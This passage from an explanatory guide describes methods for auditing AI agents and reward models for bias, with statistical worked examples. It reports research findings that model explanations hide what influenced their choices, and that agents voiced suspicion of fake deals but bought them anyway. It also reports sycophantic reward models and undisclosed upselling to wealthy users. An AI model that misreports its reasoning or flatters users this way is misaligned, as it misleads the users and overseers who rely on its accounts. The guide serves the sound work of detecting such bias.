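If the products differ, each one should appear in every slot equally often. Eight orders are enough if every product moves along one place each time, but the products then keep the same neighbours, which random shuffling avoids. In the Christmas test, the author shuffled the listings on every trip. The models bought the fake on 65% of trips when it was listed first (209 of 324) and 34% when it was listed anywhere else (993 of 2,915), a difference of about 11 standard errors. The fake's position should not have affected the models' choice, whether or not it was a good buy.

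An auditor can also vary a listing's wording instead of its position, but the agent might respond to any change at all. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which studies how AI agents choose between software tools, controls for this with a neutral edit. When the researchers added a superlative to one tool's description, agents picked that tool 35 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With the neutral edit, the excess was 2 points, so the superlative itself must account for nearly all of the effect. The researchers also gave agents two neutral listings to isolate the effect of order.

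### Step 4: send the same request for two different users

A paired-profile test sends one request on behalf of users who differ in a single trait and compares the answers. Priyanshu and colleagues place it in the same tradition as Bertrand and Mullainathan's well-known field experiment on hiring, in which employers received similar applications under different names. Names can signal several things, so every user in the flight experiment was called Alex. The researchers also checked that the users' opening remarks did not reveal their wealth. Differences between the remarks explained only 0.1–0.2% of the variation in recommended prices.

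Before starting, the auditor has to work out how many trials to run. Let d be the smallest price difference worth detecting and σ the standard deviation of recommended prices, a measure of how widely they vary within a group. The number of trials per group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when no difference exists. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d, which statisticians call 80% power. To detect $20 when prices have a standard deviation of $120,

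n = 2 × 7.84 × 14,400 / 400 ≈ 565

so the auditor needs about 1,130 trials in all. Halving the difference to $10 quadruples the number. A $200 difference, on the other hand, should show up with a handful of trials per group.

The flight experiment had 80 full-profile trials per group for each model and type of request. If prices have a standard deviation of $120, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about $19. The test would easily detect Gemini's $208 gap when users asked for the cheapest flight, but could not distinguish the $20 and $21 gaps of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 from chance. It would be more sensitive if prices vary less when everyone asks for the cheapest option, as they probably do.

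Matching the users also reduces the number of trials needed. If two paired users share everything except wealth, much of the variation in price affects both and cancels when the auditor subtracts one price from the other. If the two prices have a correlation of 0.5, about 283 pairs are enough, which halves the number of trials.

Adding a new user to the test is more useful than repeating trials with the same one. If an auditor runs 20 trials for each of 32 users, and 20% of the variation in price comes from fixed differences between users, the 640 trials contain about as much information on the average user as 640 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 133 independent trials. An auditor who treats them as 640 separate people will be far too confident in the result.

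Priyanshu and colleagues analyzed the pairs with a sign-flip test, which doesn't assume that prices follow a bell curve. If wealth makes no difference, either member of a pair is equally likely to get the higher price, so each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. Suppose six pairs give differences of $40, $30, $25, $20, $10 and −$5, for a total of $120. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these amounts, and four of them give a total at least as far from zero as $120. The p-value, meaning the chance of a result at least this extreme if wealth has no effect, is therefore 4/64, or about 6%. Six pairs can barely reach significance, even if every difference has the same sign. Sixteen pairs, the number that 32 users provide, allow 65,536 combinations and can support much stronger conclusions.

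### Step 5: correct for the number of tests

An audit of 13 models on three product lists involves 39 comparisons. Even if no model treated rich and poor users differently, testing each comparison at the 5% significance level would produce an average of 39 × 0.05 ≈ 2 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁹ ≈ 86%, so a journalist who reported only the most striking result would usually be reporting a bias that doesn't exist.

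The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 39 tests, a result counts only if its p-value is below about 0.0013. This makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real effects. Priyanshu and colleagues used Benjamini and Hochberg's more lenient 1995 method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor reports.

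The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k/m × 0.05, where m is the number of tests. They then find the last p-value that is at or below its cut-off and report it together with every smaller one. Here is an invented example with ten tests, leaving out the three largest p-values:

| k | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
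| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.035 |

The last p-value to pass is the fifth, so the auditor reports five results. These include the third, which misses its own cut-off, because later ones pass. The auditor would have reported six results without a correction and only two with Bonferroni. The 5% limit applies to the average over many audits, so a particular list of five may contain a larger share of false alarms or none. The limit holds for independent tests and for some kinds of related tests.

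No correction for multiple testing works if the auditor hides the number of tests. Someone who tries 200 traits and reports only the ten that looked promising has still run 200 tests. It is best to list the main comparisons in advance and label the rest exploratory. *Advertising to Agents*, for example, labels its breakdown by model post hoc. In that breakdown, the neutral edit raised one model's choices by 9 points, compared with an average of 2. A reader should expect a few odd figures with this many subdivisions.

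### Step 6: repeat the tests after every update

Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's position bias switched from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced the preview version with the official release. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, warns that companies also make many updates without announcing them. Auditors should therefore repeat their tests on a schedule as well as after each announced release. For identical products, the Gemini update raised the top row's share of purchases from 48% to 64%. With 200 trials before an update and 200 after, a difference of that size would be more than three standard errors.

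The pages must stay the same between rounds, or changes in the shop will look like changes in the agent. In Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, the author searched the catalogue of the e-commerce company Shopify for "coffee beans" once, saved the top 20 products and gave that list to three Claude models 50 times each. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 picked a medium roast 48 times. Since the list and the instructions never changed, the difference must come from the models. (It isn't evidence of bias against the shopper, who had expressed no preference about the roast.)

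An auditor should also record the agent's settings, such as reasoning effort. For *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort. A product's position affected the final choice mostly at the lower levels. An operator who lowers the effort to save money could therefore make an agent more biased without changing the model.

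### What did the agent look at?

The tests so far use only the page the agent is given and the choice it returns. If the agent has to request information piece by piece, an auditor can also record which pieces it requests.

A record of what an agent opens and buys helps to locate a bias. Suppose the agent buys listing A in 24% of sessions and an equally good listing B in 12%. Different behaviors could produce these same sales figures. The agent might open A in 80% of sessions and B in 40%, and buy either one 30% of the time after opening it. The whole gap then comes from what it inspects, so an instruction to open every listing should remove it. Or the agent might open both in 80% of sessions, but buy A 30% of the time and B 15% of the time after opening them. In that case, the instruction would not remove the gap.

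Wadi and Ma separated the two stages in this way and compared their agents' behavior with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people. Both groups inspected lower-ranked listings less often, but rank affected the agents less. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle.

The same researchers also built Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where a model must request each piece of product information separately. In the coffee experiment described earlier, which used Tool-Lab, eight models given a vague goal found the lowest unit price in 89% of sessions when inspection was free, but in 29% when each inspection cost a simulated $10.

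The log shows a possible reason. Under the vague goal with the $10 charge, Market Business News reports, the models often did not ask for the package's weight, which is needed to calculate a price per ounce. They also tended to skip the cents, which Tool-Lab listed separately from the dollars. Because that separation is artificial, Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in a single field, and the models could still leave out the weight. An auditor who saw only the purchases might have attributed them to poor arithmetic instead of missing information.

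It is less clear that the models were wrong. A shopper who had to pay $10 for each detail should skip most of them, since no bag of coffee is likely to save that much. With a vague goal, the lowest unit price may not have been the right answer either. At the same $10 charge, a goal that named the lowest price per weight raised the figure to 83%, which is better evidence of a problem. The models could find the cheapest coffee, but whether they looked for it depended on the wording. The working paper has not been peer-reviewed, and actual shopping assistants may get their data in other forms.

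*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler version that an auditor could copy in an afternoon. The model sees two options and the names of seven information cards in random order. It chooses up to two, three or four cards, reads them and then answers "A" or "B". Each card covers both options, so a model can't favour one by reading only about that one. Another condition allows no cards, which shows what the model chooses from the scenario alone.

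Such records show what an agent opened but not what it used. In the flight experiment, GPT-5-nano usually looked up the user's finances and then barely acted on them. The method also requires an environment that provides information in pieces, whereas an agent given a screenshot gets everything at once.

### Testing the product people actually use

Most of the experiments described so far tested a model directly through its API, which developers use to connect their own software. Consumers use a finished product, to which the operator adds instructions, memory, search and perhaps commercial partners. OpenAI objected to the flight study because of this difference. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a paper on health questions, treats the chatbot and the API as different systems even when the model version is the same. GPT-5.3 might answer the same question differently in the chatbot because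 of the chatbot's instructions or its memories of earlier chats.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues found that identical prompts could get different answers in API calls without memory and in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions. A bias in the bare model is therefore a reason to test the product, but doesn't establish that the product has it. A product can also be biased when its underlying model isn't, for example if the operator instructs it to favour a sponsor.

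An auditor can investigate the source of a bias by comparing a product with a replica of it. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Harvey and colleagues tested Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus for bias against dialects, then compared it with a replica they built on GPT-4o-mini. If a product shows a bias that a good replica lacks, the bias probably comes from something the operator added. However, the replica is only as good as the auditor's guess about the product's instructions, which operators usually keep private.

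Interface tests are also slow. Some researchers still paste questions into a chat window and copy out the answers by hand. At two minutes each, the 1,130 trials calculated above would take 38 hours for one product and one trait. Automating the trials may break the operator's terms of use, and the operator can block an auditor who sends many near-identical requests in a short time. If the agent can buy things, the auditor also has to stop it before it pays.

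Auditors have three main ways to get data on live services. One is to create test accounts. The auditor invents the users and can assign their traits at random, so differences in the answers can be attributed to those traits. But a new account has no history, and a few invented emails are a poor substitute for years of real ones. A bias that builds up as the service collects data about a user may therefore never appear.

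Auditors can also study chat logs or purchase records donated by volunteers, which contain real histories and real requests. But an auditor can't change only a volunteer's income and see what the assistant would have done. If rich volunteers got more expensive hotels, they may have asked for better ones. Purchase records also seldom list the options the assistant rejected, which are needed to calculate a delegation loss. Volunteers may not resemble other users, and a donated inbox contains messages from people who never agreed to take part.

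Browser add-ons can record what volunteers see while they use a service, as in the audit of Twitter's timeline. They capture both the options on the screen and the one chosen, and researchers can ask for ratings while users still remember the page. Interviewers in the Facebook audit got similar data by having users share their screens. However, an add-on doesn't capture activity in a phone app or options the software evaluated but never displayed. It may also stop working when the site changes its layout.

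These methods work better together. An auditor can use donated records or an add-on to decide where to look, then use test accounts to check the cause. If volunteers agree, the auditor can also resend their requests from an account without memory and compare the answers.

ABxLab, the tool behind *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, lets an auditor run a controlled experiment on an existing website without building a mock shop or needing the site's cooperation. According to MIT Media Lab, it intercepts a web page on its way to the agent and changes a price or rating or adds a nudge. The auditor must control what the agent's browser receives, which an outsider can't do if the agent runs on its operator's servers.

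Without such control, comparisons between live services are hard to interpret. Digital Trends' *Google’s AI Mode shows the same products at higher prices* reports that the firm Product Rise ran the same shopping searches at the same time in Google's AI Mode and its regular search, in the United States and Britain. When the same product appeared in both, AI Mode's price was 21.6% higher on average. But AI Mode included just 1.28% of the products that regular search returned, so the comparison covers a small and possibly unusual part of the results. The main seller also differed nearly half the time, and a different seller may offer different delivery or returns.

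The study also found that the median price was $149 in AI Mode and $100 in regular search. The comparison includes different products, so the higher median could reflect better products rather than worse deals. Google said that it had not verified the study, that both services draw on the same product data, and that shoppers can click through to compare sellers. To test for bias against the shopper, an auditor would ask both services for the cheapest offer on a specific model and compare the total prices, including delivery.

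### Are the agent's reasons evidence?

An agent's explanation of a choice may not describe what produced it, although asking for one would be much quicker. The same is true of a chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects evidence that models' explanations can omit what influenced their answers. In one experiment, researchers arranged the answer options to favour a particular one. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked it and never mentioned the arrangement in their explanations. When the favoured answer was wrong, they still wrote detailed arguments for it. In other experiments, models usually took an answer that the prompt hinted at and almost never acknowledged the hint's influence, although they would often have answered differently without it. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 are long out of date, but the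 flight experiment used recent models and had similar results. Assistants that gave wealthy users a more expensive ticket than they had asked for rarely mentioned the trade-off.

So an auditor learns little from an agent's silence about a factor. Suppose that half of all agents respond to position, and that those agents admit it 10% of the time, while the others never mention it. After an explanation that doesn't mention position, the probability that the agent responds to it is

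(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

which is barely below the 50% the auditor started with. An admission would be much more informative, but admissions are rare.

Some explanations help an auditor because they contradict the choice they are meant to explain. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to sort models' reasoning by whether it relied on a planted bias, mentioned and dismissed it, or left it out. In many of the unfaithful explanations, the reasoning led correctly towards the right answer, but the model then gave a different one. An auditor can spot such a contradiction in a single transcript.

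Similarly, when shown fake Christmas deals, the models wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those cases (43%) they bought the fake anyway. Claude Sonnet wrote that an air fryer's price might be a trap but that “nothing in the data points to that”, and then bought it. The models could have asked the shopper first, but in those 315 cases they asked only ten questions, all about slipper sizes. A user who read only the stated doubts would have thought the agents were more careful than they were.

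Auditors can also look directly for influences that a model's explanations leave out. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) calls these unverbalized biases and presents an automated way to find them using only the model's inputs and outputs. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 decides on loan applications, where the principal would be the lender, and its reasoning does not mention a factor that affected the decision.

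The stated reason still gives an auditor a hypothesis to test. Opus 5 justified its choice of coffee by writing that “a medium roast is the safest crowd-pleaser”. If that is why it chose the product, swapping the roast labels between two listings and changing nothing else should make it choose the other coffee. If it keeps buying the same one, the roast was not the reason.

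## How can developers find the bias before and after release?

An outside auditor can only send requests to a system and study its answers. A developer can also examine what the system learned to predict, test the reward model used to train it, and ask users months later whether they are happy with the result.

### Comparing the label with a second measure

A label audit tests whether people with equal scores have equal need. The developer sorts people into bands by score, then compares groups within each band on a second measure of what the principal cares about. In an invented example, the principal is a hospital whose software scores patients by predicted cost.

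| Score band | Cost, group A | Cost, group B | Illnesses, group A | Illnesses, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $2,000 | $2,000 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Middle | $5,000 | $5,100 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| High | $12,000 | $11,900 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Patients in group B are sicker at every score, as Black patients were in the health-cost case, but a developer who checks the scores only against cost will find almost nothing wrong. If the number of illnesses has a standard deviation of 2, then with 400 patients per group the middle band's gap of 0.7 has a standard error of 2 × √(2/400) ≈ 0.14, so chance is not a credible explanation. With 25 patients per group, the standard error is 0.57 and the gap could easily be due to chance.

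The second measure must not share the label's flaw. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical software, requires that the measure not be computed from the label or from the data behind the label, that a clinician accept it as a measure of need, and that it come from outside the model's data pipeline. Without such a measure, the framework treats the audit as informative only.

A blood test can meet these conditions, unlike a diagnosis. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that used age, race and body mass index to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. Compared with a standard that also counted blood tests, its scores were too low for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model took race into account. For a feed, the developer could use a survey as the second measure and compare how much users wanted to see posts with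 the same predicted engagement.

### Errors that cancel in the average

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited a public synthetic version of the health-cost data, with 48,784 yearly patient records. They first converted the commercial score into a prediction of each patient's number of chronic conditions. The predictions were almost exactly right on average, at 1.35 conditions compared with 1.36 observed.

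They then grouped patients by the features that predict illness, without using race. One group, about a third of the records, had high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. The score predicted 0.78 too few conditions for this group and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many for the four healthier groups, so the errors cancelled out in the average.

Overall, the score understated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients. Part of this gap arose because 49% of Black patients' records, but only 33% of White patients', fell in the group with high blood pressure, where the score was too low for everyone. A rough calculation from the published averages attributes about 0.2 conditions to this difference. The rest must come from different errors for Black and White patients within the same group. A developer could reduce the first part of the gap by correcting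 the score for all very sick patients, but the second part would remain.

A coverage check shows where such an audit has too little data. Modenesi and colleagues compare two groups only if each has at least 100 records in the audit sample, which held 30% of the data, or about 14,600 records. A cluster with 3% of those records would have about 440. If Black patients made up 11% of the cluster, as they do overall, they would have only about 48 records, and the researchers would report the comparison as untested. Before training a shopping assistant, a developer could similarly count records by language, income and region, and compare the counts with the people the assistant will serve.

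A label audit can miss bias if the second measure is wrong or if opposite errors cancel within a band. In simulations, Modenesi and colleagues' method did poorly when the error followed a feature unrelated to the outcome. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that even an algorithm trained on an unbiased label can treat nearly identical male and female applicants differently.

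### Pairs of answers that differ in one respect

A chatbot's developer can test the reward model before using it in training. The principal is the user, who wants a good answer. The developer takes a set of answers, changes one feature in each that should not matter to the user, and counts how often the changed version scores higher.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature. The model then rewrote each exaggerated answer back to normal for comparison, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair.

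The human judgments matter because a feature that looks irrelevant may help the reader. The models preferred list-formatted answers 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in over 50% of pairs, which is slightly worse than chance.

Small imbalances in the training data could have contributed to the bias. When only one of two answers in the data contained jargon, human raters had preferred the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses, but this only reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

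In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five openly available reward models favoured agreeing with the user. They kept only questions that a reward model got right without help, then added a user's suggested answer. The table shows how often each model favoured agreeing with the user.

| Reward model | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
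| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An ideal model would endorse 0% of wrong suggestions and 100% of correct ones. A developer who tested only correct suggestions would choose the AllenAI model, which also endorses most of the wrong ones.

The same researchers found that developers had overcorrected for length. The oldest of the five models favoured long answers to maths problems, while several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. All five also penalised doubt, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure".

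Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length, hedging and position by finding the pattern in the reward model's internal activity that corresponded to each feature and subtracting it. This didn't work for flattery, because anything that reduced agreement with users who were wrong either also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused other problems.

Fixing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that when several irrelevant features go together in the data, penalising one can push training towards the others. A developer who penalises length may get a chatbot whose answers are shorter but more flattering or more confident, so it makes sense to rerun all the tests after fixing one bias.

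A developer could test for brand bias by swapping the brand names in otherwise identical advice. Repeating the test on copies of the chatbot saved after each stage of training would show when a preference appears, but not why. Parikh compared the brands a chatbot picked at each stage in this way.

Reading through the preference data cannot replace these tests, because a reward model can also inherit bias from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical data but started from two different language models, Llama and Gemma. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and friendship. The difference was already present in the underlying models.

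A reward model that passes a bias test may still favour a feature that developers didn't think to vary. The chatbot can also acquire a bias at another stage of training.

### Holding back some of the users

After release, the most direct test is a randomised holdout. For example, a company can test whether ranking a feed by predicted clicks serves its users, the principals. It ranks the feeds of a random group by a different objective, such as stated preference, and later asks both groups how satisfied they are and what they regret.

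Engagement figures cannot replace those questions. Kleinberg and colleagues' model showed that a change that harms users can lengthen sessions as much as one that helps them, and a larger test would not distinguish the two.

Search engines have a similar problem, because a user who finds the answer on the results page has no reason to click. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) reports that one ranking change raised clicks while the estimated rate of such successful visits fell, and that another change had the opposite effect. The researchers checked their estimate against how often users came back, but returning is also a form of engagement, so it cannot prove that users were satisfied.

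Surveys need many replies to detect a small change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in satisfaction from 60% to 58%, a company needs about 9,500 replies per group. If 2% of users reply, it has to ask 475,000 in each group. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very little response to weekly surveys, even though they were kept short.

The company also has to survey people who leave. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied under both the old objective and the new one, but the new one drives away 100 of the dissatisfied users. Satisfaction among those who remain rises from 60% to 67%, even though nobody is more satisfied than before.

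Short tests miss slow harms. Imagine a change that makes people use a service 5% more but causes an extra 0.5% of the remaining users to leave each week. Total use relative to the control group after t weeks is

1.05 × 0.995ᵗ

This is 4.5% higher than the control group's after one week and 2.9% higher after four. It falls below the control group's in the tenth week and is 8% lower after half a year. A company that ended the test after four weeks would adopt the change.

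*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that watch time and questionnaire satisfaction both rose in a test on a short-video platform. The paper attributes the increases to sustained value for users, but the test ran for only seven days. It is unclear how long would be enough, since the news researchers found little or no published work on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect users.

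The groups in an experiment must also stay separate. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports a four-week experiment on a Japanese job-matching service that assigned recruiters to groups at random but measured whether users left. A user could encounter recruiters from both groups, which would blur the difference between the groups, so the researchers ran a second analysis on users who had encountered recruiters from only one.

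Satisfaction is also a weak measure when an agent hides the alternatives. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret as what the user lost by following a recommendation, which is close to delegation loss. But a traveller who never saw the $91 ticket may be happy with the $336 one despite that loss. A company could show some users the rejected options afterwards and ask again how satisfied they are.

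Even if a holdout shows no difference between the two objectives, both may serve users equally badly. The new objective can also harm a minority of users in ways the average doesn't show.

### Repeating the tests at every update

A regression test runs a fixed set of requests on the old and new versions of a system to find what got worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including bias tests in the set and running it after any change to the model, instructions or search ranking, and after any major change to the documents the system uses. Such a test should catch changes like the Gemini update that reversed a position effect.

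Overall accuracy doesn't show which mistakes an update introduces. Suppose a booking agent handles 900 of 1,000 requests correctly before an update and 920 after it. The update might have fixed 60 mistakes and introduced 40. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls the new mistakes negative flips and divides them by the number of requests that the old version got right, which gives 40/900 ≈ 4.4% here. If 35 of the 40 new mistakes favour the same airline, the update has made the agent more biased even though its accuracy has improved.

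Whether developers find a bias also depends on what they record. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often two versions of an agent choose different types of outcome, such as answering, refusing or asking a person for help. The paper notes that this measure cannot detect a change in content when the type stays the same. For example, an agent that switched from seller A to seller B would show no drift, since it completes a purchase both times.

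Test results can vary even when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave inconsistent results in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated tests. Developers should therefore run the old version twice to measure this variation, then use it as a baseline when comparing the update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes code from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed a safety test one day and failed it the next. It gives an unannounced change by the provider as a possible explanation, but one failure in a small manual test could equally be due to chance.

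Larger changes can happen under the same model name. The paper on disposition drift also cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Passing a regression test shows that known problems have not come back, but it gives little evidence about new ones. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same requests may fix its behavior only on those requests.

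### Looking inside the model

Most of the evidence on biased choices concerns race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen job applicants for an employer, the principal, and told them not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias with simple prompts, but when the prompts included a real company's culture statement or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications. Interpretability research instead studies a model's internal activity to see what influences its answers.

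In the models whose internals were open, the researchers ran examples that differed in race or gender and subtracted one group's average activity from the other's. This gave a direction u that tracks the trait. They took b, the midpoint between the two groups along u, and moved every applicant's activity v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If White applicants average 3 along the direction u and Black applicants average 1, the edit sets everyone to 2. Bias then fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, so the models seem to use a similar internal signal across tasks. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 1 to 3.7% for the two Gemma-3 models and by less than 0.5% for the other open models.

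Changing the signal changed the decisions, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. But someone has to choose the trait before testing it. A developer could look for a direction that represents a user's wealth or a brand, though the failed repair for flattery shows that some biases are harder to isolate.

An internal signal may also not affect ordinary decisions. In a preliminary draft titled *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave a Gemma model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with Black or White applicants. The model's decisions showed no racial bias, but its internal activity differed between the two sets. Adding a multiple of that difference in the middle of the model reversed nearly all decisions in one direction and few in the other.

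The multiples ranged from 5 to 40 times the average difference, far beyond what an ordinary application would produce, so this experiment alone does not show that a lender's customers are at risk. Tripathy and Buckmann could also bring out the bias by rewording the prompt or retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's parameters, which is more worrying. A lender that customises a model after testing it should test it again.

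Researchers could not trace the racial signal to specific features with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts. A search that finds no suspicious feature is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

Automated searches can suggest biases for developers to look for. The method in *Biases in the Blind Spot* has a language model propose possible influences on a decision, then varies each one in the input. Across three decision tasks and seven models, it rediscovered known biases and found others that earlier manual work had missed, including effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing. It can miss influences that the language model does not propose.

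### What laboratories publish

AI laboratories publish some of their tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has three headings under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Anthropic used the same headings in other recent cards, which makes it easier to compare models. The company says Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor in this area.

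The card also covers misleading users, invented facts and overconfidence, which bear on whether a model serves its user. Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 answered confidently while unsure. The company's card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists sycophancy among the behaviours it investigated.

The Opus 5 card's contents list has no heading for purchases, brand recommendations or the effect of a user's wealth on prices. Anthropic may test these without giving them a heading, but a model could do well under all the listed headings and still recommend a $600 flight to someone who asked for the cheapest. The list also has no heading for favouring the developer's own products. Parikh found that Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, compared with 15% for other companies' models.

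Another limitation is that models do the grading. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge political even-handedness, and *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares that judge with GPT-5 on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi objects that most of the model's card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little human supervision, and that outside testers get only days to test the model.

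A published result also applies only to the setup the developer tested. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and that it had largely fixed this by changing the instructions it gives the models on its own website. A company that builds an assistant on one of these models with its own instructions would not automatically get that fix.

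## How can accident be told from design, and who answers for it?

If an auditor shows that a travel assistant favours one hotel chain, the user would want to know whether the chain paid for the bias or the model learned it in training. The answer affects how willing the operator will be to remove the bias, and some legal duties depend on whose interests the operator was serving.

### Signs of a deliberate tilt

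The most direct test is whether the assistant's choices changed when the operator signed a deal with a chain. Suppose the chain appeared in 30% of recommendations before the deal and 45% after it. If a similar chain with no deal rose from 30% to 38% over the same months, perhaps because of a model update, the deal explains about 7 points of the 15-point rise.

Outsiders rarely know when a deal began. They can usually check only whether the favoured companies are ones that pay, which is weaker evidence because companies that advertise heavily also tend to be widely discussed online. Suppose the favoured company is a paying partner in 90% of deliberate tilts and 30% of accidental ones, and that a fifth of all tilts are deliberate. If the favoured chain turns out to be a partner, the probability that the tilt is deliberate is

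(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

A preference for the operator's own products may also be accidental. Parikh found that Anthropic's models prefer Claude, which looks like self-promotion, but developers also train chatbots to know their own names, and that training might create the same preference without anyone intending to win customers.

The absence of payment doesn't prove that a bias was accidental either. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a user who asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350, although another seller has the identical model for $300. In one version, the agent's developer has a deal with the more expensive seller. In the other, that seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, which matches values the agent learned in training. In this second version, the developer may have chosen those values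 on purpose, even though an investigator would find no payment.

An auditor can also test the model without the operator's instructions. If the bias disappears, the instructions probably caused it, though perhaps not on purpose. In Karvonen and Marks' hiring tests, a company's culture statement brought out bias, but the company presumably did not write it for that purpose. Bias that remains without the instructions may still be deliberate, because a provider also shapes an agent's reasoning through training data and fine-tuning, as Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*.

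When models from different companies share a bias, one company's sales policy is unlikely to explain it. Several companies' models, for example, recommended expensive flights to wealthy users. But companies with the same incentives can adopt the same policy independently. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when instructed to. A bias in only one model can also be an accident. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the top left corner of a shop's page and Claude did not, and it is hard to see why anyone would have planned that difference.

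Internal documents are the best evidence of intent. Cheong and colleagues mention leaked Meta guidelines that permitted the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, which shows that somebody approved the behaviour. Some documents are public, such as OpenAI's model specification of February 2025, which Desai and Riedl describe. Under it, models obey the platform first, then the developer, then the user. In one of its examples, a customer asks a shop's assistant for a competitor's product, and the assistant offers the shop's own. The assistant acts for the shop, so it is doing its job, but a customer could easily mistake it for a neutral adviser.

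An email can show that engineers knew about a bias without showing that they created it. Missing records also prove little, since companies that fear lawsuits may discard their logs. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, argues that without logs or the developer's instructions, outsiders can't tell whether a harmful output came from too little testing, a risk the company knowingly took, or a trade-off it made to prevent something worse.

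### What deliberate steering looks like

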